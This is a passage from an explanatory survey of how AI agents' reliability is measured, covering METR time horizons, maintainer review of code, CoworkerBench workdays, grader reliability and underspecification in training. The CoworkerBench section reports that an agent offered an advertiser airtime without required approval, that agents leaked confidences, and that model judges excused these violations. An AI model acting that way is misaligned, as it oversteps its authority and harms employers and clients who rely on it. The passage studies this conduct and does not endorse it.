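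Agents can also recover from mistakes, whereas an atom's decay is permanent. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of steps and never notices has an even chance of getting through about 14 steps. If it catches and repairs four out of five of these mistakes, only 1 per cent of steps leave a serious mistake unrepaired, and it has an even chance of getting through 69. Kwa and colleagues saw an improvement of this kind when they read failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating actions that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for the later reasoning model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or stopping too early, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

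Checking the finished work further weakens the link between task length and failure. A coding agent can run unit tests at the end of a long task and fix the mistakes they reveal, no matter when it made them. This works only for mistakes the tests cover, and many long tasks outside programming have no comparable check.

### Small errors over many steps

Even a tiny improvement on each step can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p and no mistake is repaired, the number of steps a model completes half the time is

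n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and uncorrected, a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99 per cent about 6,900. The last two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, although one can complete tasks ten times as long as the other with the same chance of success.

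Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan, so any failure was in execution. Small models that were almost perfect on the first step still became less accurate over many turns, while larger models stayed accurate for many more turns.

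Sinha and colleagues then inserted wrong totals into the record of the model's earlier turns. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Models still made more new mistakes when the record contained more wrong totals. A plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the way it began, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

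Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. These results are from 2025, and the task tested, adding numbers, is far simpler than the work agents do.

Hamilton's fit shows that success on METR's tasks falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. If each mistake made further mistakes more likely, success would tend to fall faster, so variation in task difficulty and recovery from mistakes probably outweigh this effect on these tasks. The effect could still matter in individual runs, because a curve averaged over many tasks can't show whether an agent that has just made a mistake is more likely to make another.

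### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's method treats tasks that take people longer as harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the results how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

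This makes it harder to compare growth rates from different periods, because models could cross the flat stretch quickly with only a modest improvement in ability. But the flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because o3 was already well past 30 minutes. If the flat stretch distorted the trend, it made earlier progress look faster, so the recent acceleration may be larger than it appears from the horizons.

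The human times are noisy. METR's analysis of its own modelling choices found that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their recorded times, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be among them. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

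A separate reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), also allowed for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. If someone gives up after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. Counting this evidence raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to better people. If it had, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time might be wrong as well.

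The horizon depends even more on whose completion times are used. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. The same agent could therefore have a horizon of 10 hours measured against contractors and between about 30 minutes and 2 hours measured against maintainers.

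When a logistic curve is fitted to a model's results, better performance can lower the model's estimated time horizon. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which lowered the predicted success rate on short tasks and raised it on long ones. With the perfect scores, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Some of the published gap between 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from the shape of the curve.

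Horizons also differ by field. Kwa writes that they are fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about 2 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, although higher-paid jobs should take people longer. An agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks may therefore have a much longer or shorter one on another set of tasks.

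### Comparing models with people at each length

People fail at long tasks too. In the 2025 study, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51 per cent) at the tasks of a minute or more. Some critics therefore want to compare models with people at each task length instead of using a fixed success rate. If people finish 40 per cent of 30-hour tasks and a model finishes 45 per cent, the model is better at that length, but its 50% horizon is still below 30 hours. Even a model that exactly matched people at every length would have a finite 50% horizon.

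Using METR's human results in this way has two problems. Kwa says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their success rate may be well below what a committed employee would achieve. METR also designed the attempts to measure how long success takes, not how often people succeed when the result matters to them.

The comparison could also make models look worse on short tasks. METR's analysis cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and models sometimes fail at tasks that should be very easy. Employers choosing between a person and a model for a job need to know how the two compare. But a fixed threshold is better for deciding whether a model can do the job unchecked. If only one failure in a thousand is acceptable, a model that fails one time in ten isn't good enough, even if people fail just as often.

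### Horizons on companies' own work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic graders, which most jobs don't. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Later work by METR found that models scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks did. Kwa adds that any task with an automatic grader can also be used to train models with reinforcement learning, so benchmarks may favour the kind of work that models have been trained on most.

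In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on their models' performance on the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

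Naam (2026) uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do. Naam puts the 80% horizon on internal work at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. From the same models' benchmark results, Naam expected horizons of about 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

Naam took those longer horizons from an extrapolation, not from METR's measurements. The extrapolation converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. By the same method, the best model on 1 September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI. That ratio looks inflated, because in November METR found a horizon of about 27 hours at only 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than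 50% ones, the best public model's 80% horizon would be 4.5 to 7 hours. This is 17 to 25 times Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI and 30 to 45 times the figure for Google. Naam's ratio of 41 for Google is within that range, but the ratio of 33 for OpenAI looks too high given METR's results.

It is much less clear that the two kinds of horizon measure the same thing. METR times people who are new to a project. If the companies estimated how long each task would take their own staff, who know the code well, their tasks would look much shorter than METR tasks of the same difficulty. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and correcting for that gap would reduce Naam's ratios to somewhere between 2 and 8. The correction is based on a handful of programming jobs and may not apply to AI research.

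The 80% threshold also makes the gap look larger. At close to 50% success, OpenAI's figure is two to four hours and METR's is 27 hours, a difference of about 7 to 14 times. The different ways of timing people could explain all of that difference. An 80% horizon is much more sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Employees sometimes ask for impossible things or leave out essential information, whereas METR removes such tasks when it finds them. If a fifth of all requests failed for these reasons, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

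An employer still has to deal with those failures. Some are the agent's fault, since a competent assistant would ask for the missing information or explain that the request can't be met. Naam's comparison is stronger evidence that benchmark horizons don't predict how much work people can delegate than it is that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

An agent can be capable of some tasks that would take a person days but unreliable at tasks that would take hours. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November, it was reporting that the same agents succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks that take two to four hours.

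Longer horizons also don't translate directly into faster work. Google's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that parts of AI research were becoming automated but that research as a whole had not sped up significantly. One reason to expect this, according to Kwa, is that although a model with twice the horizon may need help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

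## Open-ended work that has no answer key

Most of the tests described so far compare a result with a known answer or check it automatically, but much paid work cannot be graded in either way. When a consultant writes a report or a manager answers a complaint, someone has to read the result and decide whether it is good enough, so any score depends on the reader as well as the model.

### What makes a task open-ended

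People call tasks open-ended for several different reasons, which don't always occur together:

| | Proof of a stated theorem | Change to a program | Research plan | Email to a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | None, but software can check a formal proof | Tests cover part of the work | None | None |
| Several acceptable results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sets the standard | The rules of logic | The tests and the project's maintainers | Other researchers | The employer and the client |
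| Unstated goals | None | Some, such as house style | Many | Many |
| Feedback | Minutes | Hours or days | Months or years | Minutes, but often too late |

All four kinds of work allow many acceptable results, so open-ended work must be hard to test for some other reason. Mathematicians have found hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, and each is easy to grade once someone has written it out formally, because a program can check it. Deciding which theorem is worth proving, however, is open-ended, because no program can check the choice and its value may take years to emerge.

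Work is hard to grade when people set the standard but leave part of it unstated. An employer who asks for an email to a client rarely adds that it mustn't reveal another client's prices. A tester can write such expectations down as a list of checks, but an agent at work has to infer them. Even fast feedback can come too late, because the client may act on a mistaken promise in the email before anyone notices the mistake.

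A change to a program can only partly be checked automatically. Tests can show whether it fixes a bug, but the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, also care whether the code will be easy to look after. Grading the same change with tests and by maintainers' review can show how much the tests miss.

### Code that passes its tests

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers either accepted each change for merging or asked for revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

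The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR treated this rate as a perfect score and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores for the models averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

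Some rejections were for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke something else or that passed the tests without fixing the reported bug. The gap is therefore due partly to taste and partly to errors that the tests missed.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Dividing by 68 per cent assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. If some of them recognised the old human changes, the 68 per cent is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

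Most of these changes were small, and the human versions averaged about 17 lines. In the earlier *Research Update* (2025), METR's own staff reviewed work on much larger changes, whose human versions averaged more than 500 lines, and looked for missing tests and documentation as well as faulty code. In the later study, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Automatic tests also reject good work because, as OpenAI explains, programmers often write them to check for one change, not to accept every valid solution. METR's maintainers checked 27 tasks and found only one in which the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit found faults far more often, but it covered only tasks that a strong model often failed.

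In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. The result shows that even the best models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on some tasks. It doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the model's everyday work, because benchmark designers usually choose tasks that are hard for current models.

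### A workday among colleagues

In programming, tests can at least check part of the work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tests agents on everyday office work, where most of the difficulty comes from other people. It places agents in a simulated organisation for one working day. There are 100 such days across 60 occupations, and a language model plays the 482 colleagues, who have their own roles, authority and aims.

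The agent starts with a job title, a name, an email address and a folder of documents that any newcomer would receive. Work arrives by email, chat and calendar rather than as an assigned task. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 seconds on a simulated clock, so a slow model has as much time as a fast one. Another language model then grades the day against a list of checks, 566 in all, on what the agent must or must not do. The agent passes the day only if it passes every check.

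In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, so the agent has to rebuild the schedule and tell everyone affected. An advertiser has lost airtime, and its contract, which is in the agent's files, forbids the agent from offering a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attempted this task three times. It passed all 12 checks once, but in the other two attempts it offered the advertiser a slot without approval. In one of those, it later tried to withdraw the offer, which the advertiser had already received.

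Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each task three times. The last column of the table shows how often a model would pass all three runs if every task were equally hard for it.

| Model (effort) | Passed at least once | Single run | Passed every time | Every time, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 84.0% | 68.2% | 50.0% | 32% |
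| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 81.0% | 57.3% | 36.0% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 69.0% | 55.3% | 40.0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 71.0% | 47.0% | 24.0% | 10% |
| Kimi K3.1 (maximum) | 27.3% | 18.2% | 8.1% | 1% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the last figure is 0.682³, or 32 per cent. Its actual result was 50 per cent, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. But it passed 34 per cent of the tasks on some runs and failed them on others, so a manager who had seen it handle one of these days well could not count on the same result again. In half of these inconsistent tasks, the agent did something it was not supposed to do during a failed run.

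The pass mark is strict because an agent must pass every check in a day. A day has 5.7 checks on average, so an agent that passed each one independently 93.5 per cent of the time would pass the whole day only about 68 per cent of the time. Whether that is too strict depends on the checks. All lapses count equally in the score, although one unapproved promise can do more harm than all the routine work is worth and some other lapses would hardly matter.

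### Getting the work done and holding back

Barres and colleagues call a check technical if the agent can pass it alone, using what it was given, and organisational if the right action depends on other people. On average, the models passed 92.8 per cent of the technical checks and 69.7 per cent of the organisational ones. They did worst on the organisational checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, passing 61.3 per cent.

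Agents most often failed checks of discretion by giving away a secret while refusing to reveal it. An agent might, for example, reply that it can't discuss redundancies when nobody had mentioned any. On tasks with both technical and organisational checks, the strongest models failed only the organisational ones in 79 per cent of their failed runs.

More reasoning helped agents finish their work more than it helped them avoid prohibited actions. Among the nine models tested at two levels of effort, the higher level led to 30 per cent fewer failures on things the agent had to do, but only 10 per cent fewer on things it had to avoid. This may be because an agent that thinks for longer will notice unfinished work, but will question an action only if it suspects that someone else should make the decision.

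General capability was also a poor guide to whether a model kept confidences. Across 15 models, the pass rate on checks on confidences correlated at 0.30 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 0.87 for the other checks. The evidence for this difference is limited, because there are only 36 checks on confidences, and human reviewers and the judging model disagreed about them more than about the rest. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when Barres and colleagues excluded the models used to select the tasks and newer versions of those models. Stronger models did keep more confidences overall, but the three strongest set-ups still failed 31.4 per cent of these checks, compared with 8.3 per cent of the others.

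### The professionals and the choice of tasks

People also found these simulated workdays hard. Fifty-four professionals took the agent's place for 254 of them. Those who worked alone passed 39.6 per cent of the checks and 6.2 per cent of whole days, and an AI assistant raised the share of checks they passed by about 20 percentage points. On 27 tasks where people and agents faced the same checks, the average agent was 26 points ahead of the professionals on technical checks and 21 points ahead on organisational checks other than discretion. On discretion and fairness it was one point ahead, well within the margin of error.

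The comparison favours the agents. The professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, whereas an agent could read any amount in one 30-second turn. Of the missed checks they explained, the professionals said they would definitely or probably have passed 71 per cent in their own jobs. Their discretion scores, however, may be too high, because someone who runs out of time before answering an email can't reveal a secret in it. The study therefore doesn't show that agents are better than experienced employees, or that they are equally discreet.

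Like Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, CoworkerBench excludes tasks that every model used for the selection always passed. Coding agents generated 3,354 tasks and tested up to four models on them. An automatic filter passed 510 of these to the researchers, who revised the most promising and kept 100. Because this selection removed easy tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's 50 per cent isn't its success rate on ordinary workdays. The selection may also have disadvantaged the models used for it, including Claude Opus 5.5.

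The harness affects results here too, but changing it doesn't remove the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, Devin, a commercial agent with its own harness, passed 35.0 per cent of single runs. In the benchmark's harness, the same model passed 20.2 per cent at low effort and 47.0 per cent at maximum effort.

### Paid work in other occupations

Tests that use whole pieces of paid work have produced very different scores. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced members of each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

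Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) the same autumn. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and video games, along with the work a freelancer delivered for each. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

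Both tests had human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, so the difference in grading can explain only part of the gap. The tasks differed more. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and mostly produce documents, while the freelance projects took about 29 hours and often required drawings, video or sound that had to fit together. If a project has ten parts and an agent does each one acceptably 70 per cent of the time, all ten will be acceptable in only about 3 per cent of projects. An agent can therefore do most parts acceptably and still score very low on complete projects. These results are for 2025 models, and both scores would probably be higher today.

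The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports on a newer study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which popular models scored below 25 per cent on job tasks from more than 50 industries. This score could mean that models complete almost a quarter of jobs to a professional standard, or that they earn a quarter of the available marks on the average job, which would be far less useful to an employer. The three percentages don't all measure the same thing, so they can't show whether AI became better or worse at paid work between 2025 and 2026.

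### How reliable the graders are

Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes can distort the results. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of good runs that the judge passes, and d the share of failed runs that it catches. Then

reported success rate = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − d)

Suppose a judge passes every good run but catches only 30 per cent of the failures. An agent that succeeds half the time will appear to succeed 85 per cent of the time. Differences between agents will also look smaller. They are multiplied by a + d − 1, where a is the share of good runs the judge passes and d is the share of failures it catches, so a true lead of ten points will look like three.

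Barres and colleagues had five of the models they tested read 446 runs, three times each, and judge whether the agent had handled the day well, without seeing the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 per cent of the failed runs. When the judges approved a run with a failed check, they identified the problem but excused it in 14 per cent of cases, didn't mention it in 47 per cent, and described what the agent had done and called it correct in 39 per cent.

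Asking more models wouldn't have helped in the airtime case. Each of the five judges read both failed days three times, and all 30 verdicts were favourable. Claude Fable 5.2 noticed that the agent had offered the slot before the sales manager replied, but considered it "hers to schedule". A majority vote only removes mistakes that the judges don't share, and these models seem to misjudge the limits of a job in the same way whether they are doing the work or grading it.

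A model can grade much better when it is given written checks, though people had to decide what went into them. Two human reviewers discussed 150 runs until they agreed on every check, and the judging model's overall verdict matched theirs on 94.7 per cent of the runs. It wrongly passed the other eight, so the benchmark's scores may be slightly too high.

People also disagree with one another. Two reviewers who graded CoworkerBench's checks separately agreed 90.4 per cent of the time. That sounds high, but most checks have the same result, so even two people who guessed would often agree. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

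κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For these reviewers it was 0.61, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75 per cent agreement. The maintainers also disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions, rejecting nearly a third of the human changes that had already been merged. When experts disagree this much, a system can't reach 100 per cent by doing better work, because part of its score depends on who grades it.

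### Judging arguments and research proposals

Research depends on judgement that is even harder to write down as a list of checks. METR's November report, in which Kinniment and colleagues updated the time horizons, also included tasks of this kind. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. Yet the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can be competent but not worth running.

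In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task was probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a set of arguments that METR (2026) had already used in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. Nobody can grade an answer to whether utilitarianism is true, but experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts rate objections to short texts for qualities such as correctness, clarity and strength, and give each objection an overall score from 0 to 1.

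One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what someone believes. They gave almost full marks to the objection that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that Aunt Dahlia is right about what people ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the first objection 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

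According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts disagree, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. If each average rating is the argument's true quality plus independent noise, the square of this maximum correlation is the share of the variance in average ratings that comes from quality. That share would be about 72%, with noise accounting for more than a quarter of the variance.

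*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper et al., 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. One contains multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The other needs no answer key, because it looks for contradictions in a model's own answers. For instance, a model contradicts itself if it assigns a higher probability to two events both happening than to one of them happening. A model that fails this test must have given some wrong answers, though a model that passes may have done so too.

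In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Models were already close to full marks on the decision-theory questions, so most of the shortfall came from the other two tests. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to begin levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027.

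Reaching the ceiling wouldn't prove that a model has good philosophical judgement. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so the score partly measures agreement with one researcher. Cooper and colleagues also warn that the long objections they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while those written by models are more often weak, so a model could score well by recognising the writing style.

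Models have done worse at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The human figure also shows that experts would often disagree about which proposal is better.

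Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so a score slightly under 50 per cent doesn't show that a model prefers bad research. The results show no sign of the improvement seen on LMCA. This may be because a reader can find the flaw in an argument by studying the text, whereas the value of a research proposal depends on what the research will discover.

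## The argument that training cannot secure reliability across open-ended tasks

Late in 2026 the best models still missed some easy questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed only half of CoworkerBench's simulated workdays on all three attempts. These may be leftover faults that developers will remove in time. Some critics think instead that they follow from the way developers train models. Their reasoning has four premises:

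1. Training selects for good performance on the cases and checks it contains.
2. Many different learned solutions do equally well on those cases and checks, and differ elsewhere.
3. Open-ended work keeps presenting cases from elsewhere.
4. Reinforcement learning improves mainly what software can check automatically.

The conclusion is that current training methods do not secure dependable general competence.

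### Selection for the cases and checks in training

The first premise does little more than describe how training works, since a case that appears in neither the training text nor the practice problems does not directly influence the weights.

It doesn't follow that a model learns only those cases. A method that works generally may be the easiest way to do well on a great many varied problems, in which case training will favour it although nobody asked for it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at one problem. Suppose a model reasons correctly on a share p of its attempts. Correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with probability β. With a large group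 of attempts, the average training scores are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, correct reasoning scores +0.97 on average and faulty reasoning −0.24. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, although the check only looks at the final answer.

The effect depends on the gap between α and β. If a shortcut reaches the right answer as often as sound reasoning does, both scores are zero and the reward favors neither. The proof also covers only the training problems. It can't rule out that two models with the same rewards have learned different things.

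### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on a held-out test. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other kinds of cases.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of r per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of r − 1/D, so a forecaster can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A disease with r = 1.3 and D = 1 grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with r = 0.35 and D = 20. But in this model, the first peaks with about 3 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with about 58 per cent. Both fit the early data equally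 well, so a forecaster cannot use that fit to choose between them.

Underspecification differs from the shortcuts in the X-ray example because it makes identical training produce different faults. Recognising the hospital improved predictions on the training scans, so one would expect any well-trained model to learn to do it, and identical training to produce the same fault each time. D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 of BiT, a larger one that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. Some of the BiT runs also used a different method of drawing the starting weights. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies.

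| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Heavily altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the altered images, so a developer could not have used the usual test to pick the more robust copies. The larger network did far better on average, but its copies' scores still differed.

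D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with language. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on stereotypes much more than others.

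Underspecification also leaves much of the image results unexplained. Every copy of ResNet-50 lost more than 45 points on pixelated images, and the differences between copies were small compared with that shared loss. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) later found a more regular pattern than the 2020 results might suggest. It compared many kinds of model, and on most of its changed test sets, models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better. The exceptions included some artificially corrupted images and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. Ordinary accuracy can therefore be a good guide to large differences between models, but it can't help anyone choose between models with the same score.

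### What happened inside the 15-puzzle

Bhatia's puzzle model is a useful case because the whole range of possible problems is known. Each training example was a sentence in a tiny artificial language. The first 16 tokens gave the starting board, each later token named the tile to slide, and a full stop marked the solved position. A teacher program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict each next token in these solutions.

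The model scored near-perfectly on new boards after training on about 0.00001 per cent of the puzzle's more than ten trillion arrangements, which shows that it had learned something that generalised rather than memorising the arrangements.

The model's failure on a board one move from finished is surprising because every one of the million training solutions passes through such a position just before the end. But the model had almost always seen these positions after a long list of moves, rather than as the first 16 tokens. The training data is therefore as consistent with the rule "start with the kind of moves the teacher makes on a scrambled board" as with the rule "do whatever brings this board closer to the goal".

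Neither training nor testing could distinguish the two rules, because boards within 20 moves of the solution are so rare. A million random boards have roughly a 72 per cent chance of including none, and only about one in a thousand tests of 3,000 random boards would include one. A model that failed on every such board would therefore almost always get the same test score as a model that solved them all.

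Bhatia's example doesn't show that chance decided between the rules. Testing that would require training many copies from different seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did. If all the copies failed on easy boards, the cause would more likely be something in the data or the network that favours the worse rule, though the practical problem would be the same.

A developer who knew about the gap could presumably close it by adding easy boards to the training set. That is feasible for the 15-puzzle because mathematicians have counted its arrangements by difficulty, so anyone can see which ones a random sample will miss, but nobody has such a count for office work.

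### How much lies outside very broad training data

The obvious reply is that a large language model trains on much of what people have written and then on many kinds of exercises, rather than on a narrow sample of one puzzle, so little of what users ask for may be truly new to it.

The main difficulty for this reply is that tasks can require combinations of skills. A thousand separate skills can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so training data could include every skill many times and still miss most of the sets. This matters only if a model that has learned two skills can't use them together, and experiments testing this have given conflicting results.

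*OMEGA* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that required two skills at once. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed to combine them. When a problem required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that practice on individual skills improved performance on combined tasks much less than practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills.

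Other results are more encouraging. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 58.5 to 78.4 per cent, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 40.3 to 69.4 per cent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as calculations with unfamiliar structures. They stayed weak at one structure, calculations nested on the right, such as 20 − (9 − (6 ÷ 3)).

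*Select and Improve* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. The models it tested could already solve each step of a chain. Reinforcement learning extended this skill to chains of three to five steps if the models had also seen some two-step chains during supervised fine-tuning, and brought no improvement otherwise. But an earlier study found that reinforcement learning alone could teach models to combine skills, so this explanation is unsettled.

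All of these experiments used well-defined problems, mostly in mathematics. They suggest that training doesn't have to include every combination, because practice at combining carries over to longer and unfamiliar combinations. If so, training leaves far fewer tasks uncovered than the number of possible combinations implies, but it still leaves some, and a developer may not know which ones.

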